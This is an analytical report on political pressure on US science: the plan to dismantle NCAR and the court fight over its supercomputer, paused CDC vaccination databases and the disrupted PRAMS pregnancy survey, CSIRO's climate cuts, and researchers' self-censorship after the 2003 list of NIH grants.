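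Vought announced the plan on social media on December 16, without warning NCAR's managers. He described NCAR as "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country" and said that vital activities such as weather research would move elsewhere. In E&E News' *Trump team ‘breaking up’ top climate research center*, a senior White House official called NCAR "the premier research stronghold for left-wing climate lunacy". This is a clear example of partisan relabeling because the official labeled the center left-wing without naming an error in its results.

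NSF followed on January 23, 2026 with a public *Dear Colleague Letter* requesting ideas and proposals for running NCAR's observing platforms, its computing, and its training in weather and space weather modeling. Eos noted that the letter does not contain the word "climate", though NCAR is one of the world's leading climate research centers. Scientists have also left the word out of their own grant proposals. By March the prospective bidders included the University of Oklahoma and Lynker, a government contractor.

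The supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, was the first part of NCAR that NSF tried to transfer. In the year before the lawsuit, 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions used it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*. Running it costs UCAR about $29 million a year. NSF had given the public until March 13 to respond, but it told NCAR in a February 12 letter that it had already decided to transfer the center. It had internally chosen the University of Wyoming to operate it. When UCAR's leaders asked an NSF program officer in March why the agency had made the decision, he replied, "Because NSF has said so." The February letter also barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without NSF's approval, a tighter restriction than the one Hansen had complained of in 2006.

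### How officials divided weather from climate

The clearest record of the officials' reasoning is a set of emails that budget office staff exchanged on December 17, the day after the announcement. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the staff sorted the center's work.

| Part of NCAR | Main work | Treatment in the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and Global Dynamics Lab | Climate variability and long-term change | "Taking action against" its climate change research; another email suggested moving the lab to universities |
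| Atmospheric Chemistry Observations and Modeling | Greenhouse gases, pollution, smoke | In favor in one email, against in another |
| Mesoscale and Microscale Meteorology Lab | Weather modeling | Defend |
| Research Applications Lab | Practical tools, including water forecasts | Defend |
| Computational and Information Systems Lab | Computing and data | Defend |
| Supercomputing center | Simulations for all of the above | Keep, under a new operator and with less climate work |
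| Two research aircraft | Measurements in flight | Transfer to another agency |

The atmospheric chemistry group was hard to sort this way. One official listed it among the functions that fit the administration's policies, because its research supports weather, water and fire-weather modeling. A colleague replied that the office was acting against the group because its study of greenhouse gases "informs regulations on emissions that the administration does not support". Both descriptions were correct. Modeling how wildfire smoke travels uses much of the same chemistry as modeling how methane breaks down in the air.

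The plan had some basis in how the software is organized. NCAR's best-known weather program, the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), is separate from CESM, so forecasters could keep running WRF if all work on CESM stopped. An operator could also refuse any use of the supercomputer, including climate simulations.

Weather and climate research are much harder to separate within the programs themselves. WRF, a weather model, includes optional code for radiation and land surfaces that came from NCAR's climate models. CESM, a climate model, can run on an atmospheric core that the meteorology lab, one of those the officials wanted to defend, developed with weather in mind. Weather models also have to account for carbon dioxide, because it already affects how much heat the air absorbs and emits. Simulating a warmer climate is partly a matter of changing the carbon dioxide concentration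 and running the program for longer.

Some research also falls between the two categories. Martinez points out that the budget office's memo targeted a program on predicting conditions several weeks to a few months ahead. These forecasts look too far ahead to depend only on today's weather, but not far enough to count as climate projections. Farmers and reservoir managers need these forecasts, which rely on the slow changes in the ocean and soil that climate models represent.

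So the government could separate weather and climate research through budget lines and rules on computer use, but not by dividing the code. Existing weather models would keep working, and the harm would come later, as forecasters stopped receiving improvements from climate researchers. The size of that harm is uncertain, and most people who have given an opinion work in the field or campaign for it. Scientists' responses to NSF are heavily one-sided. Zhang (2026), in *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*, reports that researchers published 56 of the letters, representing hundreds of scientists, and that many credited the quality of NCAR's research to its size and to coordination between its facilities.

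### The administration's reasons

The administration said NCAR had strayed from its mission decades ago by taking up climate change research, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Plans to Dismantle Major Climate Research Center* (2025). NSF's leaders worried privately that the center had become too large and complex to adapt when priorities changed. A White House official also called some programs wasteful, including wind turbine research and efforts to make the sciences more inclusive.

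Some of these arguments deserve consideration. Voters choose governments partly to set priorities, and no laboratory has a right to permanent funding. Putting so much of a field's equipment under one manager has its own risks, and NSF is entitled to ask whether another operator would do better. The University of Wyoming was a partner in the supercomputing center from the beginning, and under the founding agreements it could eventually own the building.

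The claim about mission is weaker. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the plan, quotes the agreement under which UCAR now runs NCAR in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The agreement, which NSF awarded in 2018 during Trump's first term, lists "the prediction of weather and climate across dynamical scales" among the center's main research tasks. NCAR was therefore doing climate research at the government's request, whatever its founders intended in 1960.

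In the emails, the budget staff sorted laboratories by subject. They objected to the climate lab because its work supported the Paris Agreement, the international treaty on emissions, and to the chemistry group because its work informed regulation. Neither objection was about accuracy, and neither would have arisen if the research had pointed toward weaker regulation. Concern about size doesn't explain the emails either, since an official worried about an unwieldy organization would have looked for duplicated work or slow decisions.

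A rival explanation is that NCAR was punished for being in Colorado. President Trump had spent months pressing Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to free Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted over a breach of her county's election system. On December 15 he publicly attacked Polis for refusing, and Vought's announcement came the next day. That same week, federal agencies canceled transportation money for Colorado and denied it disaster relief. UCAR's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) states that on December 19 NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, also ended a multimillion-dollar award to UCAR for research on climate adaptation and mitigation. A White House official said that Coloradans might be better served if they had a governor who wanted to work with the president.

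The quarrel with Colorado probably explains the plan's timing better than its content. The November memo already contained the main elements, though the pressure on Polis had also begun by then. A wish to punish Colorado also doesn't explain sparing the weather labs in Boulder while acting against the climate lab. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis eventually granted Peters clemency and that she left prison on June 1, but opponents of the breakup were still going to court in August.

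### What Congress and the courts protected

Congress rejected nearly all of the cut that the president had requested for NSF in 2026. But the Senate passed the spending package on January 15 without an amendment from Colorado's two Democratic senators that would have safeguarded NCAR's funding. Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the appropriations committee, spoke against the amendment. Without it, NSF can receive almost its full budget and still dismantle NCAR, which depends on the agency.

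UCAR sued on March 16. The government argued that a court had nothing to review yet because NSF had made no final decision. At a hearing in May, its lawyer suggested that the program officer's remarks had been misinterpreted, and Judge R. Brooke Jackson replied that they were "in plain English", according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration's first move to break up Boulder-based NCAR* (2026). On June 1, Jackson barred NSF from taking the supercomputing center away from UCAR while the case continues.

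Jackson ruled on procedural grounds. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to explain their decisions, but NSF had offered no explanation. It had also ignored its own deadline for public comment, and it admitted that it had not yet properly considered the roughly 2,500 responses it received. Jackson wrote that political retaliation may have played a part, but he did not need to settle that question. He also did not rule that the government must pay for climate research. NSF could in principle read the comments, give a defensible reason and try again.

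The order also came too late to keep some of the staff, who had left because they expected a breakup, although no final decision had been made. About 60 people run the supercomputing center. Between December and April, eight employees who worked directly with its systems left, and at least half of them cited uncertainty about the organization's future. Sixteen more left other UCAR labs and facilities, and nine resigned from its community programs. Some of the 33 would have left anyway, and the court did not compare the total with normal turnover. But UCAR estimated that filling each vacated post would take six months to three years, and it was struggling to recruit.

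The injunction covers only the supercomputing center. In August the Environmental Defense Fund filed a separate lawsuit against the decision to end NCAR's climate research and close its headquarters, the Mesa Lab. UCAR was still managing NCAR in late October, under an interim president, according to *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU* (Merket, 2026). UCAR's agreement with NSF expires on September 30, 2028, nearly four months before the end of Trump's term. Even if the lawsuits succeed, NSF can open the next agreement to other bidders and define the work more narrowly, as long as it follows the rules.

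### Budgets, staff and moves abroad

Besides NCAR, the government supports climate modeling at NOAA and NASA. NOAA's research office runs the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, which has built climate models since the 1960s. NASA supplies satellite measurements and develops a model at Hansen's former institute. For fiscal 2026, the president proposed to cut NOAA by about 27%, according to WBHM's *Scientists push back on Trump plan*, and to abolish its research office, moving some of the work to other parts of the agency. He also proposed cutting NASA's science programs by 47% and its Earth science funding by more than half.

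Congress refused and kept NOAA's research office, giving the agency about $6.2 billion, close to the previous level. NASA's science programs received $7.25 billion, a cut of about 1%, including a little under $2.2 billion for Earth science.

The administration reduced the work in other ways. In April 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NOAA, ended nearly $4 million in support for Princeton University's climate research, saying the research promoted exaggerated threats and contributed to "climate anxiety" among young people. The same month officials dismissed the scientists preparing the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main report on how warming affects the country. They later took the existing edition off its website. NASA gave up the lease on its New York institute's building and sent the staff to work remotely.

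Groups outside government have kept some of the publications going. After NOAA withdrew its core support from the Arctic Report Card, a yearly review of conditions in the far north, the American Geophysical Union helped publish and distribute it, according to CIRES's *2026 Arctic Report Card finds critical support from strategic partners* (2026). The government also effectively closed its public information site, climate.gov, and a successor, climate.us, was set up outside government. Reports and websites can move this way because they need only a few editors and a modest budget, but a scientific society could not take over a satellite or a supercomputer so easily.

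Staff cuts are weaker evidence of hostility to climate science in particular, because the whole federal workforce was shrinking. The National Weather Service, NOAA's forecasting arm, is a more revealing case. It lost more than 500 people in early 2025, but that summer the administration allowed it to hire about 450. Forecasting had support in both parties, and its defenders could point to the hurricane season. Meanwhile, the administration was asking Congress to eliminate the research office that develops NOAA's future forecasting tools.

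Other countries have tried to recruit the scientists. France first did this in 2017, when President Macron responded to Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement with a grant program for climate researchers. Thirteen of its first eighteen winners were working in the United States. In 2025, Aix-Marseille University offered around 20 posts to researchers in several fields who felt threatened in America, and about 300 people applied. The European Union announced €500 million to attract scientists from anywhere in the world. In a reader poll by the journal *Nature* that spring, three-quarters of respondents said they were considering leaving the United States, but people who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll.

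These figures show that many scientists were interested in moving and that foreign governments had room for only a small share of them. But losing even a few people can matter to a modeling team if one of them is the only expert on the sea ice code. A climate modeler who moves to Paris or Hamburg may keep publishing and even contributing to CESM, but the American center still loses a colleague who would have trained a successor.

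### Australia's climate cuts in 2016

In Australia, most of the same damage happened without an open attack on the science. In February 2016 Larry Marshall, chief executive of the national science agency CSIRO, told staff that about 350 jobs would be cut or changed over two years. The oceans and atmosphere division, which measured and modeled the climate, could lose up to 100 jobs. Marshall argued that CSIRO's models had helped to prove global warming, that this question had been answered, and that the agency should now work on how to respond.

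A town deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how far the sea will rise there, and that answer comes from the measurements and models that Marshall proposed to cut. The argument for cutting them has some appeal, but it overlooks this use. CSIRO's finances were also part of the background, since the conservative government had reduced its budget in 2014. Emails released to a Senate inquiry suggested that managers were under pressure to show commercial value. One manager wrote that public good was "not good enough" unless it was linked to jobs and growth.

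Nearly 3,000 scientists from around the world signed a letter of protest, and CSIRO retreated in stages. In April it announced a climate science center in Hobart, Tasmania, with 40 scientists and guaranteed for ten years. In August, after the conservative coalition was reelected, the new science minister, Greg Hunt, told CSIRO to treat climate science as a core activity and promised 15 more jobs and A$37 million over a decade. The reversal took a new minister but not a new governing party, which is easier when neither party has made a position on the cut a test of loyalty.

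Some of the people who left CSIRO did not return. John Church, one of the world's leading experts on sea-level rise, moved to the University of New South Wales after CSIRO dismissed him. Fifteen new posts could not replace everyone who had left, and new recruits needed time to learn the models. The Australian Academy of Science reviewed the field in 2017 and recommended adding 77 climate science positions over four years.

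The ten-year guarantee ran out in 2026. In November 2025 CSIRO had announced that it would cut up to 350 more research jobs, with the largest losses in its environment unit. This time Labor was in government, and CSIRO blamed costs that had grown faster than its funding.

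## Public health surveillance at the CDC

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and publication of data on disease, injury and vaccination. A lost year is harder to make up in surveillance than in climate modeling, where a team can often run the missing simulations later. In 2025 the CDC stopped updating nearly half of its most frequently refreshed public databases without explanation. Most of the databases it stopped updating were about vaccination.

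### From state reports to a national series

Most American health data start outside the federal government. When a laboratory finds the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in a patient's sample, state rules require the laboratory or the doctor to tell the health department. Staff there remove duplicates and check the case against a shared definition. States then voluntarily send the CDC a record without the patient's name. The CDC combines the records, publishes provisional counts each week and finalizes the annual totals months later. Vaccination data follow a similar path through state registries, and other data come from surveys of randomly chosen people.

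A figure is comparable with last year's only if everyone along this chain has kept doing the same thing. *Structural biology and public health response to biomedical threats* describes a change in Idaho's reporting. Until January 25, 2022, the state did not send the CDC vaccination data on people under 18. When it began to, 177,996 doses appeared in a single day. The database recorded when someone entered or updated a record, not when the patient got the shot, so an analyst could not easily tell a rise in vaccinations from a change in reporting.

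Researchers can fill some gaps in surveillance data. *Evolution and main causes of the rising legionellosis incidence* covers 23 years of reports on Legionnaires' disease and related infections. In 2018 Washington State sent no weekly figures from week 22 to week 51, then reported a final total in week 52. The researchers spread the 34 delayed cases over the missing weeks using the pattern from 2013 and 2014. Their annual total is sound, but the weekly figures are based on earlier years, so they would not show an outbreak that August. West Virginia reported no cases at all from 1999 to 2002, and the researchers had to leave the state out for those years.

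A gap in surveillance data is permanent if there are no underlying records, as when nobody conducted a survey. Death certificates, however, stay on file. *Differences Between Urban and Rural Counties in Pregnancy-Related Deaths* (Busacker, Njie and colleagues, November 2026), an analysis of 7,357 deaths for the CDC, lacked data from Washington, D.C., for 2023 and 2024 and from the Dakotas for 2024, but those places may still be able to send the records.

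### How vaccination data acquired a party label

The first Trump administration paid for much of the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, which Republicans could have claimed as an achievement. But by the autumn of 2021, about nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans told pollsters they had received a dose. President Biden's attempt to require vaccination or regular testing at large companies turned a medical choice into a dispute about government power. Officials used case counts and vaccination rates to justify closures and mandates, which gave opponents of those policies a reason to distrust the numbers.

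Administrations of both parties also gave people reason to be suspicious. In July 2020, the Trump administration told hospitals to send their COVID-19 data to the Department of Health and Human Services instead of the CDC. In February 2022, the *New York Times* reported that the CDC under Biden had withheld much of its data on hospital patients' vaccination status, partly because it feared people would misinterpret the data.

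Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025, does not fit neatly into this division. He was a Democrat for most of his life and ran for president as an independent before endorsing Trump. He criticizes the CDC for corruption rather than on party grounds. Raw Story's *'Mass disaster' described as insiders spill on chaos at vital government agency* quotes him calling it "the most corrupt agency at H.H.S. and maybe the government". Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist and fierce critic of Kennedy, writes in *What RFK Jr.'s CDC Doesn't Want You to Know* (2026) that Kennedy canceled the CDC's flu vaccination campaign within days of taking office.

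The hostility has led to violence. On August 8, 2025, a gunman who wanted to send a message against COVID-19 vaccines fired more than 180 shots at the CDC's headquarters and killed a police officer, according to Government Executive.

By October 2026, vaccines were an election issue. The *Midterm Election Update* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research group, describes a federal shift toward fewer routine childhood vaccinations and more individual choice. The shift coincided with falling vaccination rates and a resurgence of measles.

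### The audit of CDC databases

In January 2026, Jeremy Jacobs, Garrett Booth, Noel Brewer and Janet Freilich published an audit of the CDC's public data catalog in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They downloaded the catalog's entries on October 28, 2025, reviewed 1,359 databases by hand, and kept the 82 that the CDC was supposed to update at least monthly. They classed a database as paused if an update was more than 30 days overdue without explanation. AJMC's *Unexplained Pauses Hit Nearly Half of Monthly-Updated CDC Databases, Raising Transparency Concerns* (2026) reports the counts.

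| | Vaccination | Other topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Current | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Total | 33 | 49 | 82 |

Thirty-four of the 38 paused databases had been idle for at least six months. Four of the five on other topics concerned respiratory disease, and the fifth tracked drug overdose deaths. When the team checked again on December 2, 2025, one database had resumed.

The pauses clearly depended on topic. Of the 82 databases, 38 (46%) stopped, including all 33 vaccination databases but only 5 of the other 49 (10%). If topic had made no difference, about 15 of the vaccination databases would have stopped (33 × 38/82). The chance that 38 databases picked at random would include all 33 is C(49,5)/C(82,38), or about 6 in a billion billion.

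That probability overstates the evidence because it treats the databases as 33 independent cases. Fourteen of them covered flu vaccines and eleven covered COVID-19 vaccines, and several probably drew on the same survey or team. If three teams produced all 33, and each team had a 46% chance of stopping, all three would stop by chance about 10% of the time. The number of independent sources is probably larger than three, but it is certainly smaller than 33.

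Season could also explain some of the pauses, which began mainly in March and April. Most Americans who get a flu shot get it in the autumn, so there is little new flu vaccination data after spring. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 then delayed national flu reporting. Both factors make the October count weaker evidence than the December one. By December 2 the flu season was under way and the government had been open for almost three weeks, yet 37 databases were still out of date.

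The audit cannot show what caused any single pause. The researchers say policy choices, staff shortages or long-planned program changes could be responsible. The timing doesn't help distinguish among these, because Kennedy had just taken over, the CDC was losing many staff, and the administration had told it to cut spending by about $2.9 billion, or 35%, within weeks. Vaccination tracking also requires more coordination between federal, state and hospital systems than most series do, so a staff shortage alone could have disrupted it first.

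In Scientific American's *A 'shadow CDC' is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*, Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, said the team wondered whether the cause might be political. Emily Hilliard, a health department spokesperson, replied that changes to update schedules reflect "routine data quality and system management decisions, not political direction". She denied that the CDC had stopped reporting on flu, COVID-19 or RSV, a common respiratory virus, but did not address the paused vaccination data.

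Her answer is plausible for any one dashboard, but it doesn't explain why routine decisions stopped every frequently updated vaccination database while 38 databases on other aspects of infectious disease, at the same agency and during the same cuts, stayed current. That contrast, together with Kennedy's known views, makes a deliberate downgrading of vaccination data more likely than not. But the audit has nothing like the NCAR emails, in which officials wrote down their reasons.

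Other vaccination data kept appearing. In August 2026, PBS News reported in *U.S. school vaccination rates inch down again* that school vaccination rates had fallen again and exemptions had reached a record for the fourth year in a row. The following month, the CDC released its yearly survey of teenagers, *Vaccination Coverage Among Adolescents Aged 13–17 Years* (Stokley, 2026). Both are annual series, which the audit excluded. So the administration did not suppress all the unwelcome numbers, although last year's rate is of little use to a health officer deciding where to send a mobile clinic this month.

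The count of 38 paused databases is also out of date. It dates from autumn 2025, and Freilich said in early 2026 that some of the databases had resumed since December. The audit recommended an inexpensive remedy in which each database displays whether it is current, why any updates have stopped, and when the next update is due.

### Pregnancy and food poisoning

A pause in publication does the least lasting damage when states keep collecting the data. The damage to the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS) was greater because collection itself stopped. Since 1987, the CDC and local health departments have used PRAMS to ask women about their health, care and circumstances a few months after they give birth. Fifty health departments now take part, covering more than 80% of American births.

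In early 2025 the CDC told states to stop contacting new mothers for the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS), which cut off surveys already under way, according to Black Women's Health Imperative's *A Critical Maternal Health Data System Is at Risk* (2026). The CDC also disabled the portal through which researchers obtained data from many states and put its PRAMS team of nearly 20 people on leave. Thomas (2025), writing for Arizona's public health association, linked the suspension to the survey's questions on subjects such as racism and discrimination. If that is right, PRAMS was suspended because of the administration's campaign against diversity programs rather than the dispute over vaccines.

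Most sites have since resumed collecting data. But a woman who gave birth that February can't now reliably remember how often she felt depressed in the weeks afterward, so a later survey can't replace the missed one. *Federal Disruptions to the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS)* (2026) reports that collection fell behind by three months on average. Of the sites that answered a University of Illinois Chicago survey in August 2025, 97% needed technical help with data processing and 73% had taken on complex tasks that the CDC used to do.

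The damage varied from state to state. Mississippi collected no data for most of 2025, although it had declared a public health emergency over infant deaths. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Maternal and infant health at risk in Mississippi* attributes the pause to the CDC's layoffs. Omitting Mississippi also makes national averages look better than they should, because the state has many infant deaths.

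In March 2026, the CDC asked the White House budget office for permission to continue its pregnancy survey for three years. The request, *Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS)* (2026), covers 105,300 responses, only 3% fewer than under the previous approval. The survey's funding is less secure because most sites depend on one-year extensions.

The CDC scaled back its tracking of food poisoning for reasons that seem to have little to do with partisanship. In its FoodNet program, health departments in ten states contact laboratories regularly instead of waiting for reports, which makes their counts better for measuring trends. In July 2025 the CDC reduced the number of germs they had to track from eight to two, *Salmonella* and a dangerous group of *E. coli*, and told at least one state that funding had not kept pace with costs. States still report the other six through ordinary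 channels, but a drop in those counts may only mean that busy staff reported fewer cases. One of the six is *Cyclospora*, a parasite that caused an outbreak the CDC responded to in 2026.

In September 2025 the health department also indefinitely paused a nearly ready CDC project to publish real-time data on 127 diseases that states track, after the project's team asked for approval to launch. Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025) quotes Jennifer Layden, the former head of the CDC's data office, who said that her staff had shrunk and "we couldn't rehire". An audit of missed updates would not detect the pause because it did not interrupt any existing data series.

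### Staff and leaders

Estimates of the CDC's staff losses vary with the period covered and with who counts as staff. GAO's headcounts showed a fall of 24% during 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* puts the decline at about 20%, also from government personnel data. A union-backed analysis in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* found that 3,539 of the 12,705 people employed in March 2025, or 28%, had left by May 2026. Another 271 were on paid leave and barred from their normal work, which brings the total to 30%. The 30% figure is the most relevant to surveillance because it includes employees who are still on staff but cannot do their jobs.

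Columbia Gorge News reports that a court order had protected many of those employees from dismissal but left hundreds on administrative leave. Unlike the injunction that kept NCAR's supercomputer with its operator, the CDC order preserved salaries but left the work undone.

The CDC has been slow to replace lost staff. It hired 95 people from January to July 2026, equal to 16.5% of the employees it had lost to layoffs, according to the union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). The figure was 34% at NIH and 39% at the Food and Drug Administration. The union counts roughly 50 "zombie" programs that have money from Congress but little staff, including a $6 million sickle cell data program and $41 million for Alzheimer's surveillance and prevention. The health department says that the CDC is hiring strategically and still meets its critical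 responsibilities. Democrats consider the arrangement illegal, according to Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026).

Few of these subjects are associated with a party, which is evidence that the staff losses came from a broad attempt to shrink the agency rather than punishment for a partisan label. Both the labeling and the broader cuts appear to have harmed vaccination data.

The agency's leadership was equally unstable. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* calculates that, from January 2025 to early August 2026, the CDC spent less than a month under a director whom the Senate had confirmed. The White House dismissed that director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he denied. Several senior officials resigned in protest, and Layden also left.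 KFF Health News reported that in early 2026 the administration made Jay Bhattacharya interim director while he also ran NIH.

Erica Schwartz has since taken over as CDC director. Her deputy, Jennifer Shuford, arrived in April and announced her resignation in October, saying she wanted more time with her family, according to ABC News' *CDC's chief medical officer resigns after being hired in April* (2026). That month, managers told staff that a hiring plan was nearly finished. Heckman (2026) noted in *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* that employees had been hearing similar messages since March. In November, Schwartz acknowledged that employees' trust was at an "all-time low" (Heckman, *CDC director acknowledges employee trust is at an 'all-time low'*, 2026).

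Michigan State University researchers ran an anonymous survey of CDC workers between February and April 2026 for their *State of CDC Workforce Report*. Of the current workers who answered, 85% said they were burning out. Unhappy employees may have been more willing to respond, so the true share could be lower.

### What states, universities and medical societies built

The best-known substitutes for the CDC replace its advice but not its data. In autumn 2025, state leaders formed the West Coast Health Alliance and the Northeast Public Health Collaborative to issue their own vaccine recommendations. When the CDC later cut its childhood vaccine schedule from 17 diseases to 11, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a schedule that kept the earlier recommendations. Twelve medical societies and both state groups endorsed it. Fifteen governors, mostly Democrats, also formed the Governors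 Public Health Alliance to coordinate across states.

A medical society can write a vaccine schedule with a volunteer committee and a modest staff, but disease surveillance costs more. States can share the data they already collect, but their health departments rely heavily on CDC grants, so their support is less independent than it appears. In March 2025 the federal health department canceled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health agencies, though courts blocked the cancellations in states that sued.

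Foundations have paid for some of the university work. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota, which began with a gift from a foundation set up by the Walmart heir Christy Walton, reviews published studies on vaccines but does not count cases or doses. The Commonwealth Fund and a foundation grant to Emory University supported a national meeting on rescuing PRAMS. *The Disappearance of Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS)*, from a nonprofit institute in Louisiana, proposes a local alternative called the Louisiana Maternal & Infant Data Collaborative. Volunteers have also copied CDC data, which preserves old figures but adds no new ones.

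The arrangement closest to replacing a data series works through the CDC itself. The CDC Foundation, an independent charity that Congress created to support the agency, has hired a private firm, Far Harbor, to process PRAMS data. According to the *National PRAMS Convening Report* (Hamad, Handler and colleagues, 2026), the firm will clean and weight the 2024 and 2025 data, deliver them to the CDC, and prepare public research files for 2023 through 2025. Weighting corrects for the fact that some groups of mothers are more likely to be sampled or to reply. If each state weighted its data differently, differences between states could come from the methods rather than the mothers. A single contractor can apply the same method to every state's data, but it can't recover data from interviews that never took place.

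Regional alliances have a harder problem with coverage because their data include only member states. Suppose member states contain 60% of the country's children and vaccinate 95% of them, while the remaining states vaccinate 90%. The alliance's data would show 95%, but the national rate would be 93%. The error would also be worst where vaccination was lowest, and the alliances cannot require other states to share their records. The CDC mostly lacks that authority too, but it had money for every state, common definitions and a standing that let officials of either party cooperate with it.

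Federal recommendations also have legal effects that a state alliance cannot reproduce. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private insurers must cover CDC-recommended vaccines at no charge to patients. A state can impose a similar rule on insurers it regulates, but federal law generally stops it from applying the rule to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. The CDC said that insurance would still cover all the vaccines it had downgraded, and the academy began checking this with insurers.

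Jerome Adams, surgeon general during Trump's first term, told Scientific American that the coalitions could soften some of the losses, but he worried that in the next pandemic there might be "no central authority that people trust". He said Indiana's own policies would be of limited use if a third of its residents traveled elsewhere every spring and fall break. That trust is harder to rebuild because the coalitions' members are mostly Democratic, and a conservative family may mistake their advice for the other party's position even when it matches what the CDC recommended a year earlier.

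## How researchers changed their own work after a 2003 list of health grants

Researchers can hold back their own work without being ordered to, and this loss is harder to detect than an agency ceasing to publish data, as the CDC did with its vaccination data. The best-documented example began in 2003, when Republicans in Congress challenged NIH grants on HIV, sexual behavior and drug use. NIH canceled none of them. But when the sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008) surveyed the researchers for *The Chilling Effect*, a paper in *PLoS Medicine*, half said they now left sensitive words out of their proposals, and about a quarter said they had changed or dropped studies.

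### The vote and the list

On July 10, 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania proposed an amendment to NIH's spending bill that would have defunded five grants. Four concerned sexual behavior and the fifth a panda reserve in China, according to *Politicizing research or responsible oversight?* (2003). The House defeated the amendment 212 to 210. The Scientist's *No Sex Research Please, We're American* reported that $1.5 million was at stake for the next year, a tiny sum for NIH. Toomey said research on "devastating diseases" deserved public money more than these studies did. Congress is entitled to set such priorities, but one of the grants funded a study of how mood affects sexual risk-taking, which bears on the spread of HIV.

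At a hearing that October, Republicans asked NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, including Toomey's five. The next day a committee staffer sent NIH the wrong document, which listed 157 researchers and more than 250 grants. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Gay City News' *Right Wing Group Goes Too Far* reported that several dozen of the grants had expired and at least three of the researchers were dead. Most of the researchers assumed the coalition had searched for keywords in CRISP, NIH's public database of grants, and those errors fit that explanation.

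The Republicans apologized and asked NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it. The review found all of them scientifically sound, and he defended them to Congress in January 2004. The coalition had called the grants a "total abuse of taxpayer dollars", according to The Advocate's *National Institutes of Health director defends government research* (2004). The attack on the grants was a looser case of partisan relabeling than the attack on NCAR, because the critics called the research wasteful or immoral rather than left-wing.

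### What the researchers said they did

Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers between October 2005 and June 2006, for about an hour each. They included eight of the ten whose grants had come up in Congress. She used the interviews to design a survey, which she sent in 2006 to all 162 people involved. Eighty-two (51%) completed it.

| Reported response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
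| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Changed careers | 5% (4 people) |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
| Felt pride at being on the list | 10% |
| Felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger | 37% |

The researchers removed words such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange". They avoided topics such as abortion, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents. Of the four who changed careers, two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research. Gun research has so few active authors that even two such departures would matter.

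Most respondents (71%) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect. While 55% thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behavior, only 34% thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner attributes this gap to their confidence that careful wording would protect them. Few felt able to stop seeking NIH funding, since only federal grants could pay for large projects, and all but eight had already applied again.

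Some researchers became more determined, calling their place on the list a "badge of honor" and saying it motivated them to finish and publicize their work. But they also censored themselves, so the public might not be able to tell from a grant which subject a researcher was committed to studying.

### Limits of the survey

Because 80 people didn't answer, the true share who removed words could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 80 did, to 75%, if all of them did. For dropped studies, the same calculation gives 9% to 58%. Some of the most cautious people may have stayed away out of fear, since three declined to take part because they thought someone might subpoena the data. Others were eager to speak out, so the bias could run in either direction.

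The answers also depend on researchers' memories and their own explanations of decisions made up to three years earlier. Researchers often drop projects after a bad review or a rejected application, and NIH's budget stopped growing quickly after 2003, which made grants harder to win. Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list, and she acknowledges that her study can't establish cause. Such a group would have been hard to find because other HIV researchers knew about the list and may also have changed their proposals.

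Some of the rewording began before the list existed. A *New York Times* article from April 2003, available from TGCrossroads as *Certain Words Can Trip Up AIDS Grants, Scientists Say*, reported that NIH project officers were already advising applicants to avoid sensitive terms. An NIH official told the newspaper that nobody would find this advice on paper. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers censored themselves during these years, but weaker evidence of how much the list added to that self-censorship.

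### Changing the words and changing the research

Suppose a researcher plans a study called "HIV testing among sex workers at needle exchanges in Baltimore". She could change only the description, renaming it "Health screening among women at risk at community programs in Baltimore", and still interview the same people in the same places. If she instead proposes "HIV testing among married couples at clinics in Baltimore", she will learn nothing about sex workers. Changing whom she studies is a chilling effect if she does it out of fear.

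Some of Kempner's respondents changed how they described their research, and others changed what they studied. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", while another stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to monogamous married couples. The two kinds of change can overlap. One researcher said that following a project officer's suggestions on language could mean doing a different project.

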